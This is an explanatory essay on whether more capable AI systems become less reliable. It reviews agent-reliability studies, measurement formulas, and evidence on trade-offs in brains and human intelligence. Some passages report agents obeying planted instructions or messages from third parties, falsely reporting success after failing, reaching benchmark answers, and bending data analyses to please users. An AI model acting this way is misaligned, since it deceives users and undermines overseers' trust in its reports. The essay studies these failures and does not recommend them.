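# Whether greater intelligence makes AI less stable, and whether capability and reliability can rise together

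## What capability, reliability and instability mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's capability is the difficulty and range of the tasks it can complete at least some of the time. Its reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. These are separate properties, so a gifted surgeon who sometimes misses operations is capable but unreliable. Some AI developers now openly aim to build superhuman systems, which would outperform the best humans in one field or in nearly all. It therefore matters in practice whether a mind becomes less dependable as it becomes much more intelligent.

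Much of the evidence comes from large language models and agents. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of text. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as web browsers and databases. Researchers usually test both on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the share of tasks a model completes. That number mixes capability with reliability. As *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) points out, a lower score may mean that a model can no longer do a task at all, or that it still does the task but only on some attempts.

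Suppose two agents each score 60% on 100 tasks. The steady agent always completes the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task. If each agent tries every task five times, the steady agent completes 60 tasks at least once, and the same 60 on all five attempts. The erratic agent, if its attempts are independent, completes about 99 tasks at least once (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99) but only about 8 on all five attempts (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). The erratic agent is therefore more capable but far less reliable than the steady one, even though they have the same benchmark score.

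*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures capability and reliability separately. It counts a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, which rules out a single lucky success. Reliability is the proportion of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach. The gap between the two can be wide. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve language models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Several would have ranked among the best on a single good run, because they were flawless whenever they finished the job, but they failed one or more runs entirely.

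### The four parts of reliability

Engineers defined reliability long before anyone applied the word to AI. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows an international standard in defining reliability as an item's ability to do what its users require, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. This definition suits a lift or a pump, but it suits an AI agent less well, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Demand also has no fixed pattern, because users may ask an agent for almost anything, and the software around the agent keeps changing.

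Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are stricter. They consider a reliability claim valid only if it has a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and they consider the evidence no longer valid when the model or its tools change. They and Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton disagree mostly about what to do first. Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually, but argue that measurement should not wait for them. They surveyed fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and found four concerns common to all of them under different names.

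Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. An airline's refund agent that approves a request three times out of five and refuses the identical request twice is inconsistent, whichever answer is correct. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and the refund agent scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so a high consistency score does not show that an agent performs well.

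Robustness means maintaining performance when the wording, tools, surroundings or opponent change. An agent is not robust to wording if it finds the right flight when a customer asks for one "departing Friday morning" but searches the wrong date when another asks to leave "on Friday AM". The usual measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones.

Predictability means being able to tell in advance when the system will fail. It depends largely on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A program that reviews software is badly calibrated if it reports 90% confidence in its findings and only 55% of them are correct. Calibration alone doesn't show which tasks the system will fail. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't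 help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on the tasks the system gets right than on those it gets wrong.

Limited harm concerns how severe failures are when they happen. Two office agents might each file 80% of documents correctly, with one putting the rest in the wrong folder while the other sometimes deletes them. Safety engineers multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, but this product can mislead if used alone. Breaking a rule in 8% of tasks with a severity of 0.25 gives the same risk, 0.02, as breaking a rule in 2% of tasks with a severity of 1, though few managers would consider the two equivalent. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues report harm separately and leave it out of their overall reliability score.

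Sources differ on whether safety is part of reliability. NIST lists it as a separate characteristic. Pan and colleagues include it and add two more parts for systems that act on the world, recoverability and governability. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system over time. A published "reliability" figure may include any or none of these.

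### Three kinds of instability

Instability means large or erratic changes in behaviour or goals that the situation does not justify. The word covers three things with different causes, and evidence about one is of little use for judging the others.

Variable output is a failure of consistency, as with the refund agent. Some of it is deliberate. Developers use a setting called temperature to control how much chance affects a language model's choice of words, and a higher temperature gives more varied text. Setting it to zero does not remove all the variation, because the hardware may round numbers differently from one run to the next. Variation can also be useful, as in a brainstorming tool that is meant to produce new ideas each day. A related measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a repeated mistake.

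Brittleness is a lack of robustness, meaning that a system fails suddenly under small changes. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that can add 50-digit numbers but gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then answers correctly when the user types "3913 + 92 =". A brittle system need not be variable, since a program with no randomness can give the same wrong answer every time it receives the reworded question.

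Changing goals are a separate problem. Suppose a company asks a research system to find out whether a drug works, and after some months the system is working to get the drug approved. Its output on any given day might be steady and its skills robust, so the problem appears only when someone compares its current goal with its original one. Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, which Rabanser and colleagues discuss, is a partial real example. In long conversations the chatbot's persona drifted, sometimes into hostility and sometimes into declarations of attachment to the user, and Microsoft responded by capping the length of conversations. It is doubtful that this change in manner involved a change in anything that could be called a goal.

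A system's goals can also be stable without being good. Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what the people responsible for it want, and a reliable system can lack it. As Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing something its users never intended. For example, a sales agent might sell unsuitable insurance to every elderly caller, at the same rate each week, while accurately forecasting its own success and breaking none of its rules. Its reliability makes the damage worse, because a less reliable agent with the same aim would make fewer sales. The "limited harm" part of reliability, as those researchers measure it, does not capture this damage because it covers violations of rules set in advance, and this agent does harm by achieving its aim within the rules.

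### The trade-off frontier

To ask whether capability costs reliability is to ask about a trade-off frontier: the set of designs in which an engineer can raise one quality only by lowering the other. An invented example helps. Let capability be the number of tasks, out of 100, that a system can complete at least some of the time, and let reliability be the share of those tasks that it completes on every one of five attempts. Suppose the best that any design can do is this:

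| Tasks within reach | Highest possible reliability |
|---|---|
| 60 | 90% |
| 70 | 84% |
| 80 | 75% |
| 90 | 60% |

System Ash can do 60 tasks with 70% reliability. According to the table, 90% is possible at that level, so Ash lies inside the frontier and its engineers can improve both together, for instance to 70 tasks and 80%. System Birch can do 80 tasks with 75% reliability, which puts it on the frontier. Its engineers would have to accept 60% reliability to reach 90 tasks, or drop to 70 tasks to reach 84% reliability.

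Real engineers don't have the table and see only where their own systems have been, so they can easily misread the record. If Ash's engineers had brought it to Birch's position, both numbers would have risen, and an observer might have concluded that no trade-off existed, just before further gains in one number began to require losses in the other. Careless work could also have taken Ash from 60 tasks and 70% to 70 tasks and 60%. An observer might have mistaken that for a trade-off, even though Ash was inside the frontier the whole time and both numbers could have risen.

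So the claim that greater intelligence brings instability comes in three versions, and people often argue for one with evidence that suits another.

The strongest version of the claim is that the link between greater intelligence and instability is unavoidable. Something like the table would hold for every possible mind, and no invention would allow greater reliability at the highest levels of capability. Supporting this would require an argument from principles that apply to any design, or at least a long run of failures by very different methods, each pursued with serious effort. Repeated failures by one method would not be enough. A single kind of system that gained greatly in capability and stayed reliable would refute the claim, at least for the field in which that system worked.

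A weaker version of the claim is that language models as companies now train them do face a trade-off between capability and reliability, but that some other way of building or training a mind would offer a better one. The natural test is to change the method while keeping capability as constant as possible. Zhou and colleagues studied nine pairs of models, released in 2022 and 2023, that allow a rough version of this test. Each pair had a raw model and a version of the same size with further training to follow instructions. Across their whole sample, the further-trained models were more often correct and less sensitive to rewording, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided fewer questions. The models are old, and those in each pair were not equally capable. Still, the results show that a training step can improve one part of reliability and damage another without changing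 the model's size.

Some local trade-offs fit this version. Rabanser and colleagues describe temperature as a setting that trades consistency against creativity, and suggest that training a system to be consistent may conflict with the exploration it needs to discover new strategies. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish a limit on all designs. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents could explore during development and follow a settled plan once deployed, which might avoid the conflict.

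In the third version, the link comes from priorities. Developers put most of their effort into capability, and their systems lie well inside the frontier because few people have tried hard to move them towards it. If a developer targets a neglected quality and improves it without reducing capability, there was slack. The Princeton team found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases, and the gains were uneven. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, which suggests that developers had been working on them, while consistency and discrimination improved little. The researchers say that the lagging parts may be harder to optimise or may not yet be a target, and outsiders cannot tell which because companies keep their training methods private. Those two explanations are close to the "present methods" and "priorities" versions, so the uneven gains do not show which version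 is right.

Limited budgets can also make capability and reliability appear to conflict. A company that moves twenty of its hundred engineers from capability to reliability will probably release a less capable model that year. Hiring twenty more engineers would remove that spending trade-off, but it wouldn't remove a trade-off in the model's design.

### Fixed tasks and harder tasks

People give stronger systems harder work, and this can completely hide an improvement. Suppose a firm's system gets 20 of every 100 invoices wrong. Its successor gets only 4 wrong, so the firm starts giving it contracts as well, and it gets 36 of every 100 contracts wrong. Over 100 invoices and 100 contracts, it makes 40 errors, so the firm's overall error rate is still 20%, even though the error rate on invoices has fallen by four-fifths.

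The claim that intelligence makes a mind erratic is about performance on a fixed task, so a flat or rising error rate on ever harder work is no evidence for it. Someone who has to live with the system's mistakes may still reasonably care more about the error rate on the harder work. The number of failures can also rise while every error rate falls, because people use a more capable system for more things. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody used early language models for addition, since they obviously couldn't do it. Later models could add very long numbers, which gave people reason to trust them with sums, and only after that could a failure on an easy sum surprise anyone.

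Studies do not always separate capability from reliability. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ranks ten models by their success on short tasks, which it calls capability, and again by their success on very long tasks, which it calls reliability. It finds that the two rankings differ substantially. But very long tasks are also harder, so the second ranking mixes reliability with capability as defined above. McFadyen and colleagues were more careful to separate them. Newer models solved harder tasks, which could distort a comparison between generations, so they repeated the analysis using only the tasks that every model could solve and found the same broad pattern.

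If the tasks stay fixed for long enough, the distinction between capability and reliability eventually disappears, because a system that never fails is consistent by definition and can correctly state complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues grant this objection to their work, but reply that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. In the blog post, they give a rough estimate, based on judgement rather than measurement, that accuracy on high-stakes work without human supervision would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the nature of the remaining failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level.

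## How reliability has changed as models became more capable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to find out whether reliability had kept pace with capability. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo, date from early 2024 and the newest, such as GPT-5.5, from 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

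Every agent tried every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model's maker allowed it. The team then had a language model reword each task in five ways, made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and formats of the data the agent worked with. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A language model also searched the transcripts for rule violations, such as refunds of the wrong amount.

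Accuracy, the share of attempts that succeeded, rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public record of its results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general claim, and neither tests the very long tasks that researchers use to measure time horizons.

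### Results for each part of reliability

The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than earlier ones, and each company's most capable model broke the fewest. Most of the remaining violations involved money, usually a wrong charge or refund, and few were severe.

Robustness had little room to improve because most models already coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, although the disturbances tested were mild compared with what a deployed agent meets. Most recent models also lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the instructions were reworded, but the same kind of rewording hurt several of them badly on GAIA. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that an airline task in τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage a misreading can do. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely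 different search.

Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Guessing would score 0.5 on discrimination. The most accurate agent on the tracker's leaderboard completed 80.0% of tasks but scored only 0.54.

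That agent's calibration score was 0.80, the same as its accuracy, which is the score an agent would get by claiming complete certainty on every task. Calibration can therefore improve because a model fails less often, even if its confidence is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Fewer failures can't be the whole explanation, because another agent had 74.6% accuracy, a calibration score of 0.93 and a discrimination score of 0.75.

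Consistency improved little. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. If they are right, this is a small example of greater ability making behaviour more erratic. However, reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were generally more reliable and more accurate than other models.

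### Why consistency dips when a task becomes solvable

The consistency score itself suggests another explanation. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The score is one minus the variance divided by that maximum:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in one of ten attempts scores 0.64, as does an agent that succeeds in nine of ten. Constant failure and constant success both score 1, so when an agent learns to do something it could never do before, its score must fall before it rises again.

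Suppose a model always completes 60 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 40. It has 60% accuracy and a perfect consistency score of 1. Its successor still completes those 60 every time, and completes 20 of the others on half its attempts. Accuracy rises to 70% and consistency falls to 0.80. A third model completes those 20 tasks nine times in ten, which brings accuracy to 78% and consistency to 0.93. The third model is at least as good as the first on every task and much better on 20 of them, yet it has a lower consistency score.

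The leaderboard has the shape this predicts:

| Accuracy | Agents | Consistency of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 28% | 2 | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| 44% to 71% | 8 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 75% to 80% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

The weakest agent was more consistent than the ten agents in the middle, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. Only the four most accurate agents were more consistent than it was. The team noticed the same effect within GAIA, where some models were more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they kept failing them. This may also explain some of the good consistency scores of small models. Rerunning the comparison on tasks that both a large and a small model can sometimes complete would show how much.

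The dip in consistency of outcomes probably explains less of the slow rise in overall reliability than the ceiling on robustness does. Consistency of outcomes makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so even a fall from 0.80 to 0.55 would lower the total by less than 0.03. The team measures robustness against each agent's own normal accuracy, so a poor agent can score well. The weakest agent scored 0.92 and the most reliable one 0.94, so robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, could barely change.

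Although reliability lags behind capability, it is still higher in more accurate agents. Overall reliability rises from 0.69 for the least accurate agent on the leaderboard to 0.85 for the most accurate, and its correlation with accuracy across all 15 agents is about 0.92. Some of this relationship is built into the scoring, since the predictability score rises with accuracy even for an agent that always claims to be certain. Still, the figures don't support the idea that more capable agents are less reliable overall.

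The leaderboard results are also relevant to the earlier objection that reliability becomes redundant once a model is capable enough. Three agents with accuracy between 50% and 53% had overall reliability of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73. The four most accurate agents had more similar reliability, between 0.84 and 0.87, as the objection would predict, but four agents are too few to draw a conclusion.

The first version of the study used an incorrect consistency formula. It gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored 0 instead of 0.36, which greatly exaggerated the dip. The Princeton team also reports that some agents had been able to access GAIA's answers, either in a file or on websites that hosted copies. The team blocked access to both for the final version.

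### Studies in which stronger models were steadier

McFadyen and colleagues got a more favourable result by leaving out tasks that a model cannot do. They compared three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and added results for ten models on cybersecurity tasks. On five of six benchmarks, newer models solved the tasks they were capable of on a larger share of attempts. In cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, the gains were greatest on the harder tasks. Reliability showed no clear change on the sixth benchmark, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria.

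This is good evidence against the idea that newer models are more erratic, especially since the harder tasks within their reach should have lowered their success rates.

However, the test conditions were generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model also learned after each submission whether it was correct. In the runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The improvement is therefore mainly in eventually finding a right answer. This helps a programmer who can run tests on each draft, but does little for a customer whose refund the agent processes only once.

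The September 2026 study *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* used newer models and allowed one result per attempt. Its 618 tasks are set in nine simulated apps, including e-mail, shopping and payments. Thirteen of its models tried every task four times, and the study compared the share of tasks each model solved at least once with the share it solved every time. The difference was 9 to 11 percentage points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 24 to 26 points for the next three, and 57 points for the weakest, Qwen3.5 122B.

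A model that nearly always passes has few failures to spread across tasks, so some of this difference follows from the pass rate alone. A rough way to allow for this is to treat every attempt as an independent draw with the model's overall chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 92.5% of its attempts, so it would have solved about 73% of tasks all four times (0.925⁴ ≈ 0.73) and almost all of them at least once, a gap of about 27 points. Its actual gap was a third of that. Qwen3.5 122B passed 33.1% of its attempts, which would give a gap of about 79 points, and its actual gap was more than two-thirds of that. The stronger model was therefore steadier even after allowing for its higher pass rate, because its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

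### How much of the disagreement comes from the measures

The three studies count the same results differently. The table applies each measure to a single task with five attempts.

| Successes in five attempts | Princeton consistency score | Reliability on tasks within reach | Solved sometimes but not always? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | not counted | no |
| 1 | 0.36 | not counted | yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 60% | yes |
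| 4 | 0.36 | 80% | yes |
| 5 | 1.00 | 100% | no |

When a model goes from solving a task in none of five attempts to solving it in three, its Princeton score for that task drops sharply. McFadyen and colleagues would count the same task as newly reachable, with 60% reliability. In the September study, the change would widen the gap between tasks solved sometimes and tasks solved always. When the model goes from three successes to five, all three measures improve. The measures therefore differ mainly when a model first starts to solve a task.

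This explains much of the conflict over consistency. The strongest models in the September study passed more than 90% of the undisturbed tasks and were largely past the dip. Most agents on the Princeton leaderboard were still in it, and the best four were starting to recover. Consistency seems to fall and then recover as a given set of tasks becomes easier for models. But developers and customers keep moving on to harder tasks, so some of the work people give agents will always be at the unreliable stage.

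The choice of measure doesn't explain everything. McFadyen and colleagues did not test the effect of rewording, or whether a model can identify which of its answers are wrong, two of the areas where Rabanser and colleagues found weak or uneven progress. The favourable results on repeated attempts therefore don't show that those weaknesses have lessened.

### Misleading surroundings

The September study also tested how agents handle four kinds of trouble in the simulated apps. Someone other than the user might send a message asking to change the task. For instance, a friend might suggest a different password from the one the user had chosen. A record might contain a planted instruction, or a contact might ask for something that required an app outside the task. An action such as a payment might also return an error that left it unclear whether the payment had gone through.

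With all four present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The researchers stress that the strongest models lost the most, which is true in percentage points. The top five dropped by 46.7 points and the bottom five by 24.5. But the bottom five started with much lower pass rates. Relative to their original rates, the top five lost about 50% and the bottom five about 56%, so greater capability gave a little protection on this measure.

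The four kinds of trouble also affected strong and weak models differently. Stronger models coped much better with unclear errors, because they more often checked what had happened before trying again. Messages from other people hurt them more, even in proportion, partly because they were more likely to read them. The most capable agents read the message in about 95% of runs or more, and the weakest in only 50% to 60%. Among agents that read it, the stronger ones showed no clear tendency to obey more often. GPT-6 Astra followed the message in 20% of those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 57% and the weak Qwen3.5 122B in 41%.

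Models of similar capability also differed greatly in robustness. GPT-6 Astra passed 90.8% of tasks in clean surroundings and 72.5% with all four kinds of trouble present. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 92.4% and 27.5%. Each model ran only once per task, but a 45-point difference over 618 tasks is too large to be due to chance. This means most of these models are well inside the trade-off frontier, if one exists, and their makers could make them much more robust without giving up capability.

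For all five of the strongest models that ran four times, the gap widened between the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap grew from 9 to 27 points. The researchers conclude that the strongest models became less consistent, which is true in the ordinary sense. But Sol's pass rate had also fallen to 29.5%. At that rate, independent attempts would have produced a gap of about 75 points, roughly three times the actual one. Most of the extra variation is to be expected from a model that now fails more often.

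In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) studied a subtler kind of pressure, a hint about the answer the user would like. They created 60 months of price records for 50 imaginary hospitals, some of which had merged. Because they made the data, they knew that mergers eventually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others. Fourteen models analysed the records. One version of the request asked whether prices rose after mergers. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and a third said the user wanted to show that they did not. Most models answered each version 30 times.

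The models that were most accurate when the request was neutral, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, were also among those that changed their estimates most to suit the user. When the user wanted to see no effect, these models' estimates moved strongly towards zero. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and more easily swayed. The pattern held when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops and kept the structure of the data the same.

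This is the most direct evidence for a trade-off among these studies, but the way Allen and Peterson measured pliability may exaggerate it. They divided the change in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate. An accurate model's estimate that falls from 3% to 1% therefore changes by two-thirds, while an inaccurate model's estimate that falls from 15% to 13% changes by only 13%, although both fall by two percentage points. A model that never finds the effect also can't suppress it. Allen and Peterson also marked each analysis out of nine for its methods and conclusions, and the best models lost the most marks under pressure. That result doesn't depend on the division, but a model that starts with few marks has few to lose. Comparing only models with similar neutral estimates would be a fairer test.

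Even so, it is a failure that capable models changed their estimates at all, because the evidence was the same in every version. The changes went in the direction the user wanted, so random variation doesn't explain them. Allen and Peterson suggest that models can skew the result more easily when they are able to see several ways of analysing the data and infer what a user hopes for. They leave open whether this link is fundamental or a product of current training, and they propose training models to keep their conclusions steady under such pressure. A model that learned to do this and stayed just as accurate would show that the link is avoidable.

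### Wrong answers and false reports of success

Zhou and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Nature* did much to spread the idea that bigger models are less reliable. They sorted answers from models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model declined the question or failed to address it. Larger models with more training gave more correct answers. Like the instruction-trained models described earlier, they also avoided fewer questions, often giving plausible wrong answers instead. This can leave users worse off, because a plausible mistake is harder to notice than a refusal. The researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for people to trust the models completely.

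Later models have improved in some respects. Rabanser and colleagues found that early models often expressed high confidence on tasks they then failed, while recent Claude models' confidence matched their actual success rates much more closely on GAIA. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be underconfident there. On τ-bench, however, nearly all the agents were still severely overconfident. For most of them, excluding the tasks with the lowest confidence did not raise accuracy on the rest.

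The September study measured how often agents that failed a task told the user they had succeeded. In clean environments, the eight weaker models, which passed between 33% and 66% of tasks, falsely reported success in 90% to 98% of their failures. The eight stronger models did so in 45% to 94% of theirs. The stronger models also failed less often, so the difference for users was large. DeepSeek V3.2 falsely reported success in about 39% of all its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 5%. This runs against the trend that Zhou and colleagues described, although agents carrying out tasks are not directly comparable with models answering questions. The results also don't show whether an agent knew it had failed or believed it had finished.

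Much of the advantage disappeared in misleading environments, where the stronger models claimed success in 72% to 94% of their failures. Often the agent had followed a message from someone else and then told the user that everything had gone as requested. Very few agents stopped and said they could not finish. Developers can train models to admit failure, but training that rewards guessing works against this.

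## Trade-offs in evolved minds and whether built minds share them

Language models are only one kind of machine, and companies have been building them for only a few years, so their record can't show that greater intelligence would make every possible mind less stable. Biology seems to offer a more general argument. Brains have been evolving for far longer, and if greater intelligence had no drawbacks, one might expect natural selection to have produced it already.

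The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig developed this argument in 2011, writing about drugs that people take to improve their thinking, not about AI. Some improvements look biologically easy. For example, producing more of one receptor in the brain's hippocampus would improve memory, yet they knew of no natural population with this change.

Hills and Hertwig's explanation rests on four premises. Extra attention, memory or self-control helps with a task only up to a point. Strengthening one ability tends to weaken others. Natural selection has pushed human abilities towards the best balance that the body and its surroundings allow. When something disturbs that balance, the mind loses more in one ability than it gains in another. They conclude that a "supermind", enhanced in every field at once, is possible but extremely unlikely. They argue that anyone who wants to improve the human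 mind needs to know what has limited it, but they don't claim that the mind is perfect.

### How more focus can lower performance

Hills and Hertwig use a model of attention to illustrate the limit within a single task. A person works on one goal for t seconds and then takes 5 seconds to switch to another. The total payoff from one goal is F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), so each extra second adds less than the one before. The payoff per second, counting the switch, is F(t)/(t + 5).

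| Seconds on each goal | Payoff from the goal | Payoff per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.067 |

The best time to leave a goal is when its reward per second falls to the average over the whole cycle, or F′(t) = F(t)/(t + 5), which happens here at about 2.9 seconds. Someone who stays for 10 seconds collects almost all of the goal's reward but gets about a third less per second than someone who leaves at the best time. A drug that lengthens attention would therefore help a person who switches after one second but harm a person who switches after three.

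Drug studies show something like this pattern. In one that Hills and Hertwig cite, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In another, which tested how well people found links between words, amphetamines helped weak performers and made strong performers worse. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because people who score unusually low in one session tend to score higher in the next, whether or not they take a drug.

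The calculation doesn't depend on neurons, so it applies equally to a software agent deciding when to stop searching. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, the models that replaced good medical answers with worse ones had a version of this problem.

However, the calculation concerns how long a mind should persist, not how able it is. Suppose a second mind collects its payoff twice as fast, so that the 0.6 in the formula becomes 1.2. Its best time on each goal falls to about 1.9 seconds, and its payoff per second rises to 0.130. Even if it still switched after 2.9 seconds, it would earn 0.123 per second, more than the slower mind could earn with perfect timing. Greater ability raises the payoff for any given persistence time, and the hump in the curve shows only that persisting for too short or too long a time lowers it. This premise carries over to machines, but it doesn't link intelligence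 to instability.

### How one ability can cost another

Hills and Hertwig's standard example of competing traits is the human pelvis. A wider pelvis would make birth safer but walking on two legs less efficient. They argue that mental abilities compete in the same way, and much of their evidence comes from unusual people. Savants combine an exceptional skill with poor performance elsewhere, and researchers have produced savant-like skills in healthy volunteers by using magnetic pulses to temporarily switch off parts of the brain. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed limitless but who had trouble remembering faces. Every change of expression looked to him like a new face, perhaps because he couldn't separate important details from trivial ones.

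Other trade-offs are milder. People with a large working memory, the store that holds information during a task, often fail to notice their own name in a nearby conversation. Geneticists bred "Doogie" mice with enhanced memory, but the mice were also more sensitive to pain.

These cases show that some abilities compete, but they are weak evidence about general intelligence, because researchers studied savants and Shereshevskii for how uneven their abilities were. Across the population, people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. This suggests that people differ more in their overall mental resources than in how they divide them among abilities. Each person may still face trade-offs, just as every household has to choose how to spend its money even though rich households tend to have both bigger homes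 and better holidays than poor ones.

Biologists bred some lines of guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that relative brain size differed by 9% after only two generations, and that cognitive ability differed too. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that the larger-brained fish did better on cognitive tests, but that brains use a lot of energy and compete with other tissues that also need a lot of it. The trade-offs it describes involve energy and other organs, not erratic behaviour.

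### Why the balance point matters

The last of the four premises is mathematical, and a made-up example shows what it requires. A mind has 100 units of some resource to divide between abilities A and B, and the aim is the highest total score. Its score in each ability is ten times the square root of the units that ability receives, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

| Units for A and B | Score in A | Score in B | Total |
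|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 70 and 30 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 138.4 |
| 20 and 80 | 44.7 | 89.4 | 134.2 |
| 40 and 60 | 63.2 | 77.5 | 140.7 |

An even split is best. Moving 20 units from B to A from that point gains A 13 points and loses B 16. The loss will exceed the gain at any best balance of this kind, because one more unit there is worth the same to either ability. With diminishing returns, each further unit moved from B to A then adds less to A and takes more from B.

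If a mind instead starts with 20 units for A and 80 for B, moving 20 units from B to A gains 18.5 points on A and loses only 12 on B. Hills and Hertwig also say that when an ability is below its best level, the gains from raising it exceed the losses.

The result also assumes a fixed budget. With 140 units split evenly, both scores rise to 83.7. But if 120 of those units go to A, its score rises to 110 and B's falls to 45, well below where it started. If A stands for capability and B for reliability, the mind has become less reliable because of how someone split the larger budget, even though it was enough to improve both.

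### Intelligence and mental illness in humans

If very high intelligence made people prone to mental illness, as many people believe, that would be the closest human parallel to a mind that becomes less stable as it becomes more able. In a survey of 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test, members reported more disorders than national averages would predict. But Mensa members may not be typical of intelligent people, because adults choose whether to join, and parents and teachers often have children tested because of behaviour problems.

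Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* by using UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. They compared 16,137 people whose test scores were at least two standard deviations above the population average, roughly the top 2%, with 236,273 people nearer the average. The high scorers had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. No mental disorder was significantly more common among them.

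The high scorers did have more of some physical problems, with 93% higher odds of being short-sighted and 13% higher odds of having an allergy. Intelligence itself may contribute to these problems, since some evidence suggests that genes link it to short sight. They may also reflect how such people live, for example in cities, where allergies are more common.

Volunteers for health studies tend to be healthier than average, and very few of these volunteers had schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) used a more complete sample, because nearly all Norwegian men born in the 1970s had to take the army's ability tests at about 18. The researchers matched the scores of 272,351 men with diagnoses that doctors gave them between 36 and 40. The share with a mental disorder fell steadily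 as ability rose, from 30% in the lowest of nine ability groups to 10% in the highest.

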